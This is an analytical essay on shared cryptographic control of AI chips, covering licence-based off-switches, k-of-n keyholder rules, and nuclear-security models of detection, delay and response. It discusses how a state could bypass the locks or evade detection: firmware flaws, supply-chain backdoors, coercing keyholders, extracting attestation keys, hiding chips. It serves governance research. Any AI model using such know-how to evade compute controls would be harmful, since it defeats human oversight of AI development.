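# Is the Delay from Shared Control of AI Compute Worth Having?

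## What is shared control of AI compute, and why would it only slow a state down?

AI compute means the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. Whoever holds a large data centre normally decides everything its chips do. Under multi-keyholder control, several independent parties, called keyholders, would each hold a secret cryptographic key, and the chips would work only while enough keyholders kept signing permissions, called operating licences. Chips with the necessary hardware built in are called governed chips.

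Suppose a government sends troops into a data centre on its own soil that holds 100,000 governed chips. Five keyholders share control of the chips: that government, two foreign governments, the foreign company that designed the chips, and an international agency. Any three of them can sign a licence that lets the chips run for a week. The current licence has four days left, so until it expires the government can run whatever it wants on the chips. The government then signs a new licence, but the chips stop because the other four keyholders refuse to sign.

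The government now holds chips that it cannot use because it lacks the required signatures. It has engineers, laboratories and money, and it tries to get the chips running without those signatures for as long as other people let it. The bypass time is the time from the seizure until the government is using those chips, or unlocked substitutes, at scale without the keyholders' consent.

### How a chip checks a licence

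The most explicit account comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie's design scatters thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", through each chip. Each block does some minor but indispensable job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance stands at zero and the block does not do its job.
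2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the keyholders.
3. Keyholders who consent use their private keys to sign that number and send back the result, which is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer hardwired into the circuit. A public key can confirm a signature but cannot produce one, so the block contains no secret worth stealing.
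5. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block stops again.

Each licence works for only one nonce, so nobody can save an old licence and reuse it later. Petrie puts the odds that a new nonce matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10²⁵, even after five years of licensing a million chips. 10,000 of the blocks would take up about half a per cent of the space on a current AI chip.

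Shared control uses a permission that expires instead of a simpler "off" command because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore call expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

Whoever seizes the chips can still use them until the current licence expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network link does not halt legitimate work, but this could also give a seizer days of use. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so the seizer would lose whatever remained if the seizure interrupted the electricity or departing staff switched it off.

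### Whose signatures, and how many

Cryptographers write the consent rule as k-of-n, meaning that at least k of the n keyholders must sign. All-of-n is the case where k equals n. In the example above, the seizing government holds one of five keys, and how much power that gives it depends heavily on k.

| Signatures required | Further signatures the government must obtain | Refusals that stop the chips |
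|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 5 |

An all-of-n rule, which requires every keyholder, is the hardest for someone trying to seize the chips to satisfy, because one keyholder out of reach is enough to keep the chips from running. It is also the most likely to fail in ordinary times, since a lost key, a quarrel or a keyholder's deliberate refusal can stop the chips too. Requiring fewer keyholders tolerates such failures, but it also means a seizer has fewer people to win over.

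The most developed proposal for international use combines two of these rules. David Dalrymple came up with the idea, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it in a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA. A flexHEG would put the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, openly documented processor. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, inspect what goes in and out, and block computations that break a set of rules. The keyholders could change those rules by signing new firmware.

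*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how the signing might work. All the keyholders, probably major states or blocs, must sign a change to the rules. Each signed update expires after a set period, three months in the paper's example, and the device then locks or drops to a small permitted level of use. If the keyholders cannot agree on the next update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one, so that no single keyholder can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

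This arrangement restricts a government that carries out a seizure less than "all must sign" suggests. Changing the rules requires every keyholder's agreement, but keeping the government's chips running under the current rules requires only a majority. If three great powers hold the keys, a government with one key needs the support of one other keyholder. If it acts just after an update, it needs no one else's support for almost three months. How much it could do in that time depends on the current rules, and it could do less if they already forbid very large training runs without special approval.

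Aarne and Petrie also mention a licence that any one of several major states could sign. No single government could then cut users off on a whim, because all the signatories would have to refuse. But the licence would not delay a signatory that seized the chips. Protecting users from abusive keyholders calls for a lower k, while delaying a keyholder that seizes the chips calls for a higher one. The states most able to seize a large data centre are also mostly the ones that would insist on holding a key.

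### Rules on the chip, or only proof of conduct

Agreements that enforce rules on the chip itself use locks. Other agreements would only verify what each party does and leave any response to the other parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, would let large data centres stay where they are, in private hands, as long as the relevant parties monitor them. Some of the tools for verification are simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year.

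*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds a blunt means of enforcement. Inspectors have continuing physical access, and as a last resort the operator cuts power to the whole facility from a single point. This works as long as the operator cooperates or obeys someone who does. In the troops example, it raises an alarm but causes no delay, because the power switch is inside the building with the troops.

So it is a little surprising that Aarne and Petrie, who helped design the locks, expect verification-only agreements to be the more stable kind in most circumstances. They get there with a small model of two rival blocs. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning an AI race is worth W, and a race ends in catastrophe with probability d. The bloc that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability p, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Breaking the agreement then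 pays only if

W × (1 − d) × p > 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 0.1, p has to exceed 0.74. Aarne and Petrie argue that under verification alone, p stays fairly near one half, because the other bloc sees the breach and can start using its own unrestricted chips at once. Locks can raise p, because a bloc that has secretly found a way past them can use its chips without restriction while its rival is still trying to unlock its own.

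The numbers deserve little weight because the model treats defeat by a rival as no better than nuclear war, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic, and does not cover a seizure within one country. But it is still true that a lock also delays the states that would have to respond, if their chips are under the same lock. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for cases where breaking the rules even briefly could give someone a decisive advantage. The ability to respond in the same way would then come too late, and locks would be the safer choice. They estimate that with near-real-time verification, the violator might have to gain that advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

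### What exists today

Very little of the locking hardware exists yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness as of April 2026. Ansari classed embedded off-switches and flexHEGs as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and ranked shared cryptographic control of training runs lower still, as "speculative". Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a version of shared control in which all parties approve each large run before it starts. Ansari found no prototype of any such scheme and no settled answer to basic questions such as what happens if a signatory fails to reply.

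Some of the technology needed for shared control is already on the market. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused in at manufacture, checks that its firmware bears a valid signature, and can prove facts about its configuration to a remote party. NVIDIA built these features for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. Ansari cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the features do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that new firmware could perhaps make existing chips depend on periodic authorisation, which would be among the quickest options but correspondingly less secure.

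Locks built into the chip would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get them into all the leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts in earnest. Even if one had started when they published, in April 2025, the transition would finish around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest. Add-on hardware for existing chips might shorten this, but it may also be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip.

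### Why a state gets through in the end

A lock could achieve denial, which would keep the government from ever using the chips, or delay, which would let it use them later than it wanted. The designers would like denial. Petrie and colleagues want enclosures that resist even highly motivated states, and Petrie and Aarne describe a response that would permanently disable a chip before an attacker got around its protections. If that worked every time, the troops would capture only unusable chips. But Aarne and Petrie do not count on it, and write that the enclosure could not, at least at first, be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access to the device.

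Possession is what makes the difference. A thief has to work quickly and in hiding, whereas a state in its own data centre can bring in specialists, ruin some chips to learn about the rest, and try again after each failure. A rough formula shows what the bypass time would then consist of:

bypass time ≈ D + (N × c) / m

D is the time to find a method that works, N is the number of chips the state needs, c is the skilled labour per chip, and m is the number of teams working in parallel. If the state needed 10,000 chips, the scale at which Petrie's design is meant to prevent unauthorised use, and each chip took one team a day (an invented figure), a hundred teams would need a hundred days on top of D. Thousands of separate security blocks would lengthen the delay by raising c. Ansari considers physical work on thousands of individual chips economically implausible even for very capable states.

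But if the weakness lies in software or firmware that all the chips share, c is close to zero, so the second term nearly disappears and the state can unlock everything soon after it unlocks the first chip. D can shrink as well, because a state can buy the same model of chip and do its research years before it seizes anything. Ansari sees the more serious danger in the supply chain, where a state could plant a weakness in an entire production run. A country that designs or makes the chips might be able to bypass the lock almost immediately, in which case the lock would restrain everyone except the state best placed to abuse it.

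There appears to be no published estimate, in these works or elsewhere, of how long a state would take to bypass these locks. Petrie's paper gives a figure of about a year for one variant of the security block, but this is only the time needed to guess a valid licence, with a forced delay of one second per attempt, after five years of ordinary licensing have leaked half of the block's stored secret. The "weeks or months" that people quote for these locks is therefore an assumption, and the real time could be shorter or longer.

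The government may not need to touch the chips. In the example, it lacks two signatures, and it can bribe, threaten or persuade the people and institutions that hold the keys. A company has staff and assets in many countries, and a small foreign government may depend on the seizing state for gas or protection. Storing the keys in secure hardware and dividing them among several parties helps prevent theft, but does little to stop a keyholder from signing under duress. The protection depends on how many of the n keyholders could bear the consequences of refusing that particular government, which may be far fewer than n.

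The remaining way for a state to escape shared control is to get other chips. While governed chips are still being phased in, large stocks of unlocked ones will sit in other buildings. A government that can seize one data centre can probably seize several, so there is no assurance of a long delay during this period. Later, the state would have to make its own chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state with its own chip industry could gradually leave a rule-enforcing agreement by producing chips without locks, and they add that this "would give others a chance to react". That delay could be long, because when they wrote, no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips.

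### Three adversaries with different clocks

So far, "the state" has meant a single actor that can use all its resources. But the same lock would delay a faction inside a government, a whole state acting openly, and a state acting in secret by quite different amounts of time.

A faction, such as a president's inner circle or a group of generals, can put guards on the door, and if it captures the right ministry it also captures the country's own key. But it may not have the chip laboratories or the few hundred specialists the work requires, and those specialists may have doubts about who is in charge. Its bypass time is plausibly longer than the state's, and in the meantime its own officials, courts and soldiers may still turn on it. The technical literature has overlooked this adversary. Ansari's threat levels run from commercial evaders through well-funded non-state groups to nation-states,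 and Petrie's main opponent is a clandestine billion-dollar project outside government. Yet a short delay could matter most against a faction, because a few weeks is a long time in a disputed seizure of power.

Petrie calls a whole state acting openly the "ambitious" threat model. Such a state can use all its laboratories in parallel without hiding the work, so its bypass time is probably the shortest that an honest lock will face. But everyone knows from the first hour what the state is doing. Other governments therefore have the entire bypass time to act, though they may not be able to do anything with it.

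A covert state does its research in advance, perhaps on chips that it has reported lost in transit, and must work around inspectors and any traces the enclosures preserve. Secrecy slows it down, but the other parties can start responding only when they notice, and by then the bypass may be nearly complete. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly bad version, in which a state finds a flaw that unlocks large numbers of chips quickly, frees its own, and then refuses to sign further updates for anyone else's. Extension by a majority is partly a defence against this because it keeps the other states' chips running, but those chips would still be subject to the old rules while the rival's would not.

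## When does a delay change the outcome?

A lock that holds for sixty days doesn't change the outcome if nobody acts during that time, because the state still gets its chips, in March instead of January. People who design security for nuclear sites have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because a determined attacker with tools and time will get through any fence or vault door. They plan around when the guards learn of the attack, how much longer the attacker needs at that point, and how long the guards take to arrive.

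### Delay counts only after detection

Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) divide protection into detection, delay and response in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons and the protection of nuclear sites. Delay before detection may deter some attackers, but they call it "of no value" against one who comes anyway, because it gives the guards no extra time. Delay after detection has value only if it lasts until the guards arrive. If they arrive eleven minutes after the alarm, a wall that holds for ten does not change the outcome.

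Whitehead and colleagues also don't count an alarm as detection until a person has judged it to be real. For governed chips, an odd reading from a sealed enclosure or a rumour of soldiers at a data centre doesn't give anyone time to respond until someone who can act on it believes it.

Together these rules set a deadline for detection. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, defines the critical detection point as the last point on the attacker's path at which detection still leaves more time than the response needs. If the bypass takes 60 days and the response takes 40, the critical detection point falls at day 20. An alarm on day 15 leaves 45 days, which is enough for the response, but an alarm on day 25 leaves only 35. If the response takes longer than the whole bypass, even an alarm in the first hour is too late, so there is no critical detection point.

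Whitehead and colleagues assume that an attacker will exploit this by hiding until the critical detection point and hurrying after it. A covert state could do the same, working quietly in a laboratory until day 20 and then using every engineer it can find. Keyholders who first noticed the attempt then would be too late.

*Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia training exercise, describes a saboteur who climbs the outer wall of a nuclear site, runs to the reactor building, breaks through two sets of doors and places explosives on plutonium. This takes 320 seconds. For the first 144 seconds, there is only about a 3% chance that anyone notices, so nearly half of the total delay is almost no help to the guards. The guards need 146 seconds to respond. The critical detection point, the last point at which an alarm leaves them enough time, comes during the run to the reactor building, when 164 seconds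 of the attack remain. With that 18-second margin, the guards have a 54% chance of arriving in time. Cutting their response to 90 seconds raises it to 88%, and two more minutes of barriers around the plutonium raise it to 99%, after which another sensor on the inner fence adds nothing.

### The probability of interruption

The critical detection point treats every time as known, but a response that usually takes 40 days might take 25 or 60. Sandia's method for handling this is called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, presented it as something an analyst could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* includes it as an appendix, *EASI Model*. With one chance of detection, the formula is

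P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(T > R).

P(I) is the probability of interruption, meaning that the responders hear of the attack and arrive in time. P(D) is the probability of detection, and P(C) is the probability that the alarm reaches the responders. T is the delay remaining when the alarm goes off, and R is the response time.

Sasser (1978), in *Users Guide for EASI Graphics*, shows how to calculate the last term. Sasser assumes that T and R are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too. Its mean, μ, is the average remaining delay minus the average response time, and its variance, σ², is the sum of the two variances. So

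P(T > R) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Sasser's program replaces Φ with a quicker approximation, which would change the results below by about 0.01 at most.

Here is an invented example for governed chips. The bypass takes 60 days. The other keyholders have a 0.8 chance of detecting it on day 10, and word is certain to reach the governments that could respond, so P(C) is 1. The response takes 40 days. The average remaining delay is 50 days, which gives the responders an average margin of 10 days, and the standard deviation of that margin is 25 days. Then

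P(I) = 0.8 × 1 × Φ(10/25) = 0.8 × 0.655 ≈ 0.52.

If better locks add thirty days to the bypass time, the average margin rises to 40 days and the probability of interruption to about 0.76. A response that is thirty days faster has exactly the same effect. But how much those extra thirty days of bypass time are worth depends heavily on how fast the response was to begin with:

| Response time | P(I), 60-day bypass | P(I), 90-day bypass |
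|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 10 days | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40 days | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 70 days | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 200 days | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Extra delay changes the outcome only when the remaining delay is close to the time responders need. Responders who need 3 days would nearly always be in time without it, and those who need 200 days would still be too late with it. One more day of bypass time adds about 1.2 percentage points to the probability of interruption when the response takes 40 days, compared with 0.2 points when it takes 3 days. However long the delay, the probability cannot exceed 0.8, because one attempt in five goes unnoticed.

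Sasser's own example has the same steep section. An intruder who sets off the alarm on a building's outer door needs 3.6 more minutes to reach the target, and the guards need 4 minutes. The guards have a 0.35 probability of interrupting the intruder, which would rise to nearly 0.9 if they were one minute faster.

The zeros in the bottom row are partly due to the 25-day standard deviation, which is too small for a response that takes 200 days. *Path Analysis* sets most standard deviations at about 30% of the average. With a standard deviation of that size, thirty extra days of delay would raise the probability of interruption from a little under 1% to about 2.5%, which is still a small gain.

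The timing of detection matters as much as the other two times. If the alarm comes on day 40 instead of day 10, the probability of interruption falls from 0.52 to 0.17. A second chance of detection adds little if it comes late. Sasser adds up the contribution of each chance, weighted by the probability that all the earlier ones failed. If the keyholders miss the bypass on day 10 but have a 0.9 chance of noticing it on day 35, the probability of interruption rises by only 0.05, because day 35 is well past the critical detection point.

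### The seizer takes the easiest path

EASI analyses one path at a time, and Sasser points out that it doesn't include a way to choose that path. Whitehead and colleagues look for the critical path, the one on which the attacker is least likely to be interrupted. The choice of path matters a great deal for governed chips, because a government can also coerce keyholders or obtain unlocked chips.

Suppose the hardware would hold for 60 days, but the two keyholders whose signatures the government lacks give in after 15. An alarm on day 10 then leaves only 5 days before they give in, and the probability of interruption drops to about 0.06. Spending heavily to make the hardware hold for 90 days would not raise that probability. Whitehead and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a plant installs a costly vault door in a wall that someone can get through in seconds with hand tools.

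A claim that a lock gives two months of delay is true only if the quickest way around the lock takes at least two months, and that way may not involve the hardware at all.

### Long licences leave less delay

Because seized chips keep running until the current operating licence expires, the lock costs the seizer only the days on which the chips are unusable:

lost use = bypass time − days left on the licence,

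or zero if the licence outlasts the bypass. With a 90-day licence and a 60-day bypass, a seizer who moves just after renewal loses nothing. Its engineers finish a month before the licence would have stopped the chips. With a 7-day licence, it loses about 53 days.

A seizer can't always choose its moment, though. A faction that acts because it has just lost an election may find the licence nearly new or nearly expired. The last column below assumes that the seizure is equally likely to fall on any day of the licence period:

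| Licence period | Use lost if the seizer moves just after renewal | Average use lost if it moves at a random time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0 days | 20 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 53 days | about 57 days |

The two ends of this table resemble real proposals, the three-month updates for flexHEGs and a weekly rule that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in *d/acc* (2025). Under his rule, industrial AI chips would run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all provided signatures each week.

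Buterin was planning for a different emergency, in which AI close to superintelligence began to look dangerous. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. The signatures would therefore cover all devices at once, with no practical way to authorise one without the rest. To deny the 53 days to a single government that has seized a data centre, the signatories would also have to stop everyone else's industrial AI chips, and they may spend some of the response time arguing about whether to do so.

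A long licence shortens the delay less if the chips also enforce rules against large training runs. A bypass that takes sixty days to develop could then still delay such a run by sixty days, even if the licence lasts longer than that.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions licences that run out after a fixed amount of computation instead of a fixed time. Unlike a calendar licence, such a licence doesn't run down while the chips sit idle during the confusion of a takeover, so the seizer loses none of its allowance while it sorts out staff and power. But it caps what the seizer can compute without a new signature, however long the dispute lasts. A government that planned ahead could leave its chips mostly idle before the seizure and start with nearly a full allowance, so the keyholders would want to keep each allowance small.

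The delay also depends on what happens to the chips when their licences expire. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which chips without a valid licence fall to 1% of their normal performance. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that leaves roughly the computing power of 1,000. Over 53 days, the data centre would do about half a day's normal computing, so a large training run would make almost no progress. But the computing power of 1,000 chips might be enough to keep running a model that is already trained, which may be most of what a faction needs if it wants AI for surveillance or propaganda.

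Petrie and colleagues would let the keyholders shorten or lengthen the update interval. The keyholders could reduce everyone's work by issuing three-month updates in quiet times, then switch to weekly ones when a government looks unstable. They would have to switch before the seizure, because a seizer would have no reason to install the shorter interval on chips that already hold a three-month update.

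Petrie and colleagues also discuss "binding commitments", in which an owner places its own chips under a rule for a fixed time. The chips become free when the commitment lapses, so a government could escape by waiting. They suggest that each party renew some time before the commitment runs out, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. If renewal is due 30 days early, other states get 30 days' notice before the government has done anything to the hardware. If the government tries to break free sooner, any time needed for a bypass would add to that notice.

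### When the seizer can dismiss the guards

Sasser assumes that remaining delay and response time are independent, which is reasonable for a burglar, who can do little about how quickly the guards arrive. But a head of government can slow the response during the bypass by replacing officers who might refuse orders, closing the courts, moving air defences to the data centre and offering foreign governments reasons not to intervene.

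If, in the invented example, these efforts add a quarter of a day to the work for every day the response lasts, the 40-day response takes about 53 days, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.52 to 0.36. Detection may also speed up the bypass, because a state that no longer needs to keep the work secret can assign all its laboratories to it. If that halves the remaining delay to 25 days while the response still takes 40, the probability of interruption is 0.22. With both effects, it is about 0.10.

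More delay would still help in these cases. It stops helping if the seizer can obstruct the response as fast as the responders make progress, because then the response never finishes. Delay can also weaken the seizer. Supporters who expected a working data centre may drift away from a leader whose chips have stopped, and the response would then speed up as the bypass dragged on. EASI has no term for either effect, and better locks won't settle which one dominates, because that depends on politics.

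The word "response" is also a problem, because a nuclear plant has one guard force under one commander, while a seizure might involve several governments watching one another. Suppose three states could respond, each with a 0.66 chance of acting in time after an alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that enough of them act in time is 0.96 when any one can stop the seizure alone, and below 0.3 when all three must act. If they will only act together, the chance is 0.66 in both cases. Linking their decisions therefore improves the odds when stopping the seizure takes a coalition, but lowers them when one government could have done it alone.

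The response can also take longer if institutions wait for one another. If the courts, foreign governments and the army each need 15 days, the whole response takes 15 days when they act at the same time. It takes 45 days if foreign governments wait for the courts and the army waits for foreign governments. With the other figures in the example unchanged, this waiting lowers the probability of interruption from 0.74 to 0.46.

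A bell curve is a doubtful model for bypass times, because exploiting a shared firmware flaw might take days and working chip by chip might take months, with not much in between. An "average of 60 days" might be an even chance of 5 days or 115. If the alarm comes on day 10, it is too late to interrupt the fast bypass, but responders have plenty of time to interrupt the slow one. The overall probability of interruption is then about 0.40 instead of 0.52, and almost all of the drop comes from a flaw that the keyholders may not know exists. An average bypass time is therefore misleading without the chance of a very short one.

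### Arriving in time is not the same as winning

P(I) is the probability that the responders arrive in time. Sasser assumes that they are then strong enough to hold the attacker up until reinforcements come. Whitehead and colleagues distinguish arrival from "neutralisation", or stopping the attacker. *Path Analysis* multiplies the probabilities of the two to get the effectiveness of the whole system. If the governments that act in time have an even chance of stopping the seizure, the 0.52 in the example becomes 0.26.

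This also limits what can count as a response. A diplomatic protest on day 12 is quick, but it doesn't stop the engineers from working. Sanctions that begin on day 12 and start to hurt on day 150 have a response time closer to 140 days than to 2.

Aragon calls neutralisation "very difficult to measure" even at nuclear plants, where planners can stage mock attacks with real guards. Against a government that has seized a data centre and may have nuclear weapons, a tabletop exercise is about the most realistic test anyone could run. Even if a lock's bypass time were well tested, estimating the probability of neutralisation would still be almost entirely a matter of judgement.

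Even a successful response may leave some of the damage in place. If other states cut the power to a seized data centre on day 45, its chips stop, but any model that the seizer trained or copied out before the licence expired can still run on chips elsewhere.

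## Would anyone notice the locks being bypassed in time?

In the invented example, the keyholders had a 0.8 chance of noticing the bypass on day 10. That estimate is too pessimistic if troops occupy the data centre, because everyone would know on day 0, and probably far too optimistic if a few engineers are quietly taking chips apart in a laboratory.

### In an open seizure, the argument is about what it means

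A government that occupies a data centre is unlikely to announce that it is breaking the locks. It can say that it is guarding the chips against sabotage, enforcing a court order or rescuing a bankrupt operator, and for the first few days any of these might be true. If two factions both claim to be the government, the other keyholders also have to decide whose explanation to accept. If they spend three weeks working out what is happening, they have no more time left to respond before the locks are bypassed than if they had noticed nothing until day 21.

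The keyholders could shorten the argument by agreeing in advance which acts count as a breach, whatever reason the government gives. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, treats refusing access to an inspector as a possible "anomaly" because the refusal stops the agency from concluding that nothing is wrong. The agency doesn't first have to prove why the state refused. A rule for governed chips might count 48 hours without inspectors or working cameras as a breach. A government with an honest reason could usually avoid a breach by letting the inspectors in, though real fighting around the building might keep them out.

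### Covert work is hardest to see while there is still time

A state secretly trying to bypass the locks needs only a few chips while it looks for a method that works. It leaves traces on thousands of chips only when it applies the method at scale, and by then it may be too late to respond.

Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors pick chips at random and check them for tampering. This is much more likely to catch large-scale tampering than a few chips opened for research. Suppose inspectors check 30 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre. If the state has already opened 10,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one opened chip is about 96%. If it has opened only ten, the chance is about 0.3%. For a 50% chance of finding at least one of those ten, the inspectors would have to check about 6,700 chips. If the state finds a firmware flaw through its research, it may be able to bypass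 the locks on the other chips without opening them.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. The other two parts are preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules and keeping new chips under control. Satellites can find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide its chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000. A laboratory for researching how to bypass the locks could be small enough to fit in a 12-metre container.

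### Licences, attestation and seals

Keyholders can easily notice when chips stop renewing their licences, because they issue the licences. With weekly licences they would notice within a week, but with three-month updates the bypass could be complete before they found out. The owner can also blame a missed renewal on a network fault or a dispute over terms. Punctual renewal is not much reassurance either, because a state working on a bypass in secret would keep renewing on time for every chip outside its laboratory.

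Attestation can be quicker. The chip signs a report about its own state, such as which firmware it is running, and a remote party checks the signature. If reports are due every hour, the keyholders learn of a missing one within the hour. But power cuts, repairs and bad cables, which are common in a large data centre, also stop reports.

An attacker who extracts a chip's secret key can keep sending valid reports after the chip has been taken apart, hiding tampering that silence might have revealed. Ansari points to Intel's SGX, a feature meant to protect data even from the computer's owner, in which researchers repeatedly found weaknesses. It is also unclear whether rival states could ever rely on such reports. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives expert estimates for verification built into the hardware that range from two years and tens of millions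 of dollars to "total impossibility".

A broken seal shows that someone has opened a device, but not whether they learned anything from it, and the owner can blame a careless technician. Without a camera on the device, nobody finds out until the next inspection. Aarne and Petrie suggest power logs, in which each device records when it was off and the owner has to explain the gaps. The logs make it awkward to borrow a chip for a week, but an inspector learns of a gap only by reading them.

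Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard against states. The hardware must ensure that an attack leaves traces inspectors can later find, but it doesn't have to keep a state out. For companies and non-state groups, breaking the locks should cost more than complying, while states should expect others to find out if they break them. Nuclear safeguards work in roughly this way, since the IAEA can't physically stop a state from diverting uranium either.

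That is a good argument for an agreement between states that will have to deal with one another for decades, because evidence found a year later can still have consequences for the state that cheated. It is much weaker for a lock meant to delay a state by 60 days. A mark that an inspector finds on day 70 proves that the bypass happened, but by then the state is using the chips. Tamper evidence therefore helps the delay only if inspections are frequent, and Ansari accepts that inspections are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

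Seals also don't protect against the danger Ansari considers most serious, a weakness planted in a whole production run, because nobody has to open those chips. Aarne and Petrie would test about one finished device in a thousand by examining its circuits in detail. If a state had planted the weakness in 1,000 chips, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But the test would miss a weakness in the approved design, because every chip would match that design.

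### Chips reported lost

Every large owner loses some chips for innocent reasons. If 2% of the 100,000 chips failed each year (an invented rate), the owner would write off 2,000, and a bypass team could do years of research on a small share of them. Other chips disappear in transit. Ansari notes that passive detectors help less with chips than with nuclear material, because a chip hidden in a suitcase emits no radiation.

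Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that an owner could no longer just say that a device broke. They would also have chips prove roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. But the server can't tell a chip that has been switched off from one that has broken, because neither can reply.

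Someone has to compare the registry with what is in the racks to find out that chips are missing. It is also hard to say how many missing chips should cause alarm. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. There is no such number for chips, because the number that matters depends on what the state wants them for. A large illegal training run would need many compromised chips, but Aarne and Petrie think that getting a powerful model out of the protected hardware might take only one. And a state with 100,000 chips may need only ten of them to research a bypass that it could later use on the rest.

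The registry would also start with a large gap. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. Most of those million are probably in ordinary use, but they are ten times as many chips as the data centre in the example holds, and a state could hide a few thousand more among them.

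### Power, purchases and people

Power meters respond within minutes, but they would mostly detect a bypass after it had succeeded, because researching one uses little electricity. At a seized data centre, consumption would fall when the licence expired and rise again when the unlocked chips restarted. If engineers had to unlock the chips one by one, the first small rise might still come weeks before most of them were running, though the owner could explain it as a test of the cooling system. The power meters that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes could detect tampering and report remotely, but they couldn't reveal what the chips were computing.

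A hidden data centre can be mistaken for some other heavy user of electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing work, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Software that combines power use with other signs, such as network traffic, has recognised training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to fool it.

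Equipment purchases can give an earlier warning. Opening a chip and rewiring its circuits takes specialised equipment, such as a focused ion beam, which a state might order months before it seizes any chips. But chip makers and universities buy the same machines for ordinary work, and a state with its own chip industry already has them.

Intelligence agencies could notice the people working on a bypass. Aarne and Petrie suggest watching for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changes, and for companies that look like fronts. To detect a bypass, agencies would watch for hardware security specialists who stop publishing or move to an unnamed employer. This could reveal the attempt during the research stage, when the most time is left. But a change of job proves very little, and an agency with better evidence may refuse to show it for fear of exposing its source.

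A whistleblower can reveal what the work is for, which meters can't measure. Five of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include protection for whistleblowers. The chance of a leak grows with the number of people involved. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of talking in any month, a research team of 20 has about a 2% chance of at least one leak that month, while a hundred three-person teams unlocking chips have about a 26% chance. This warning, too, is therefore more likely to come late, after teams have started unlocking chips. The state can also choose people who are unlikely to talk, and claim that anyone who does is a disgruntled employee or a foreign agent.

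### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA has had to decide how quickly it needs to detect a diversion. It starts from the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb. Its 2001 glossary gives these figures:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
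| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

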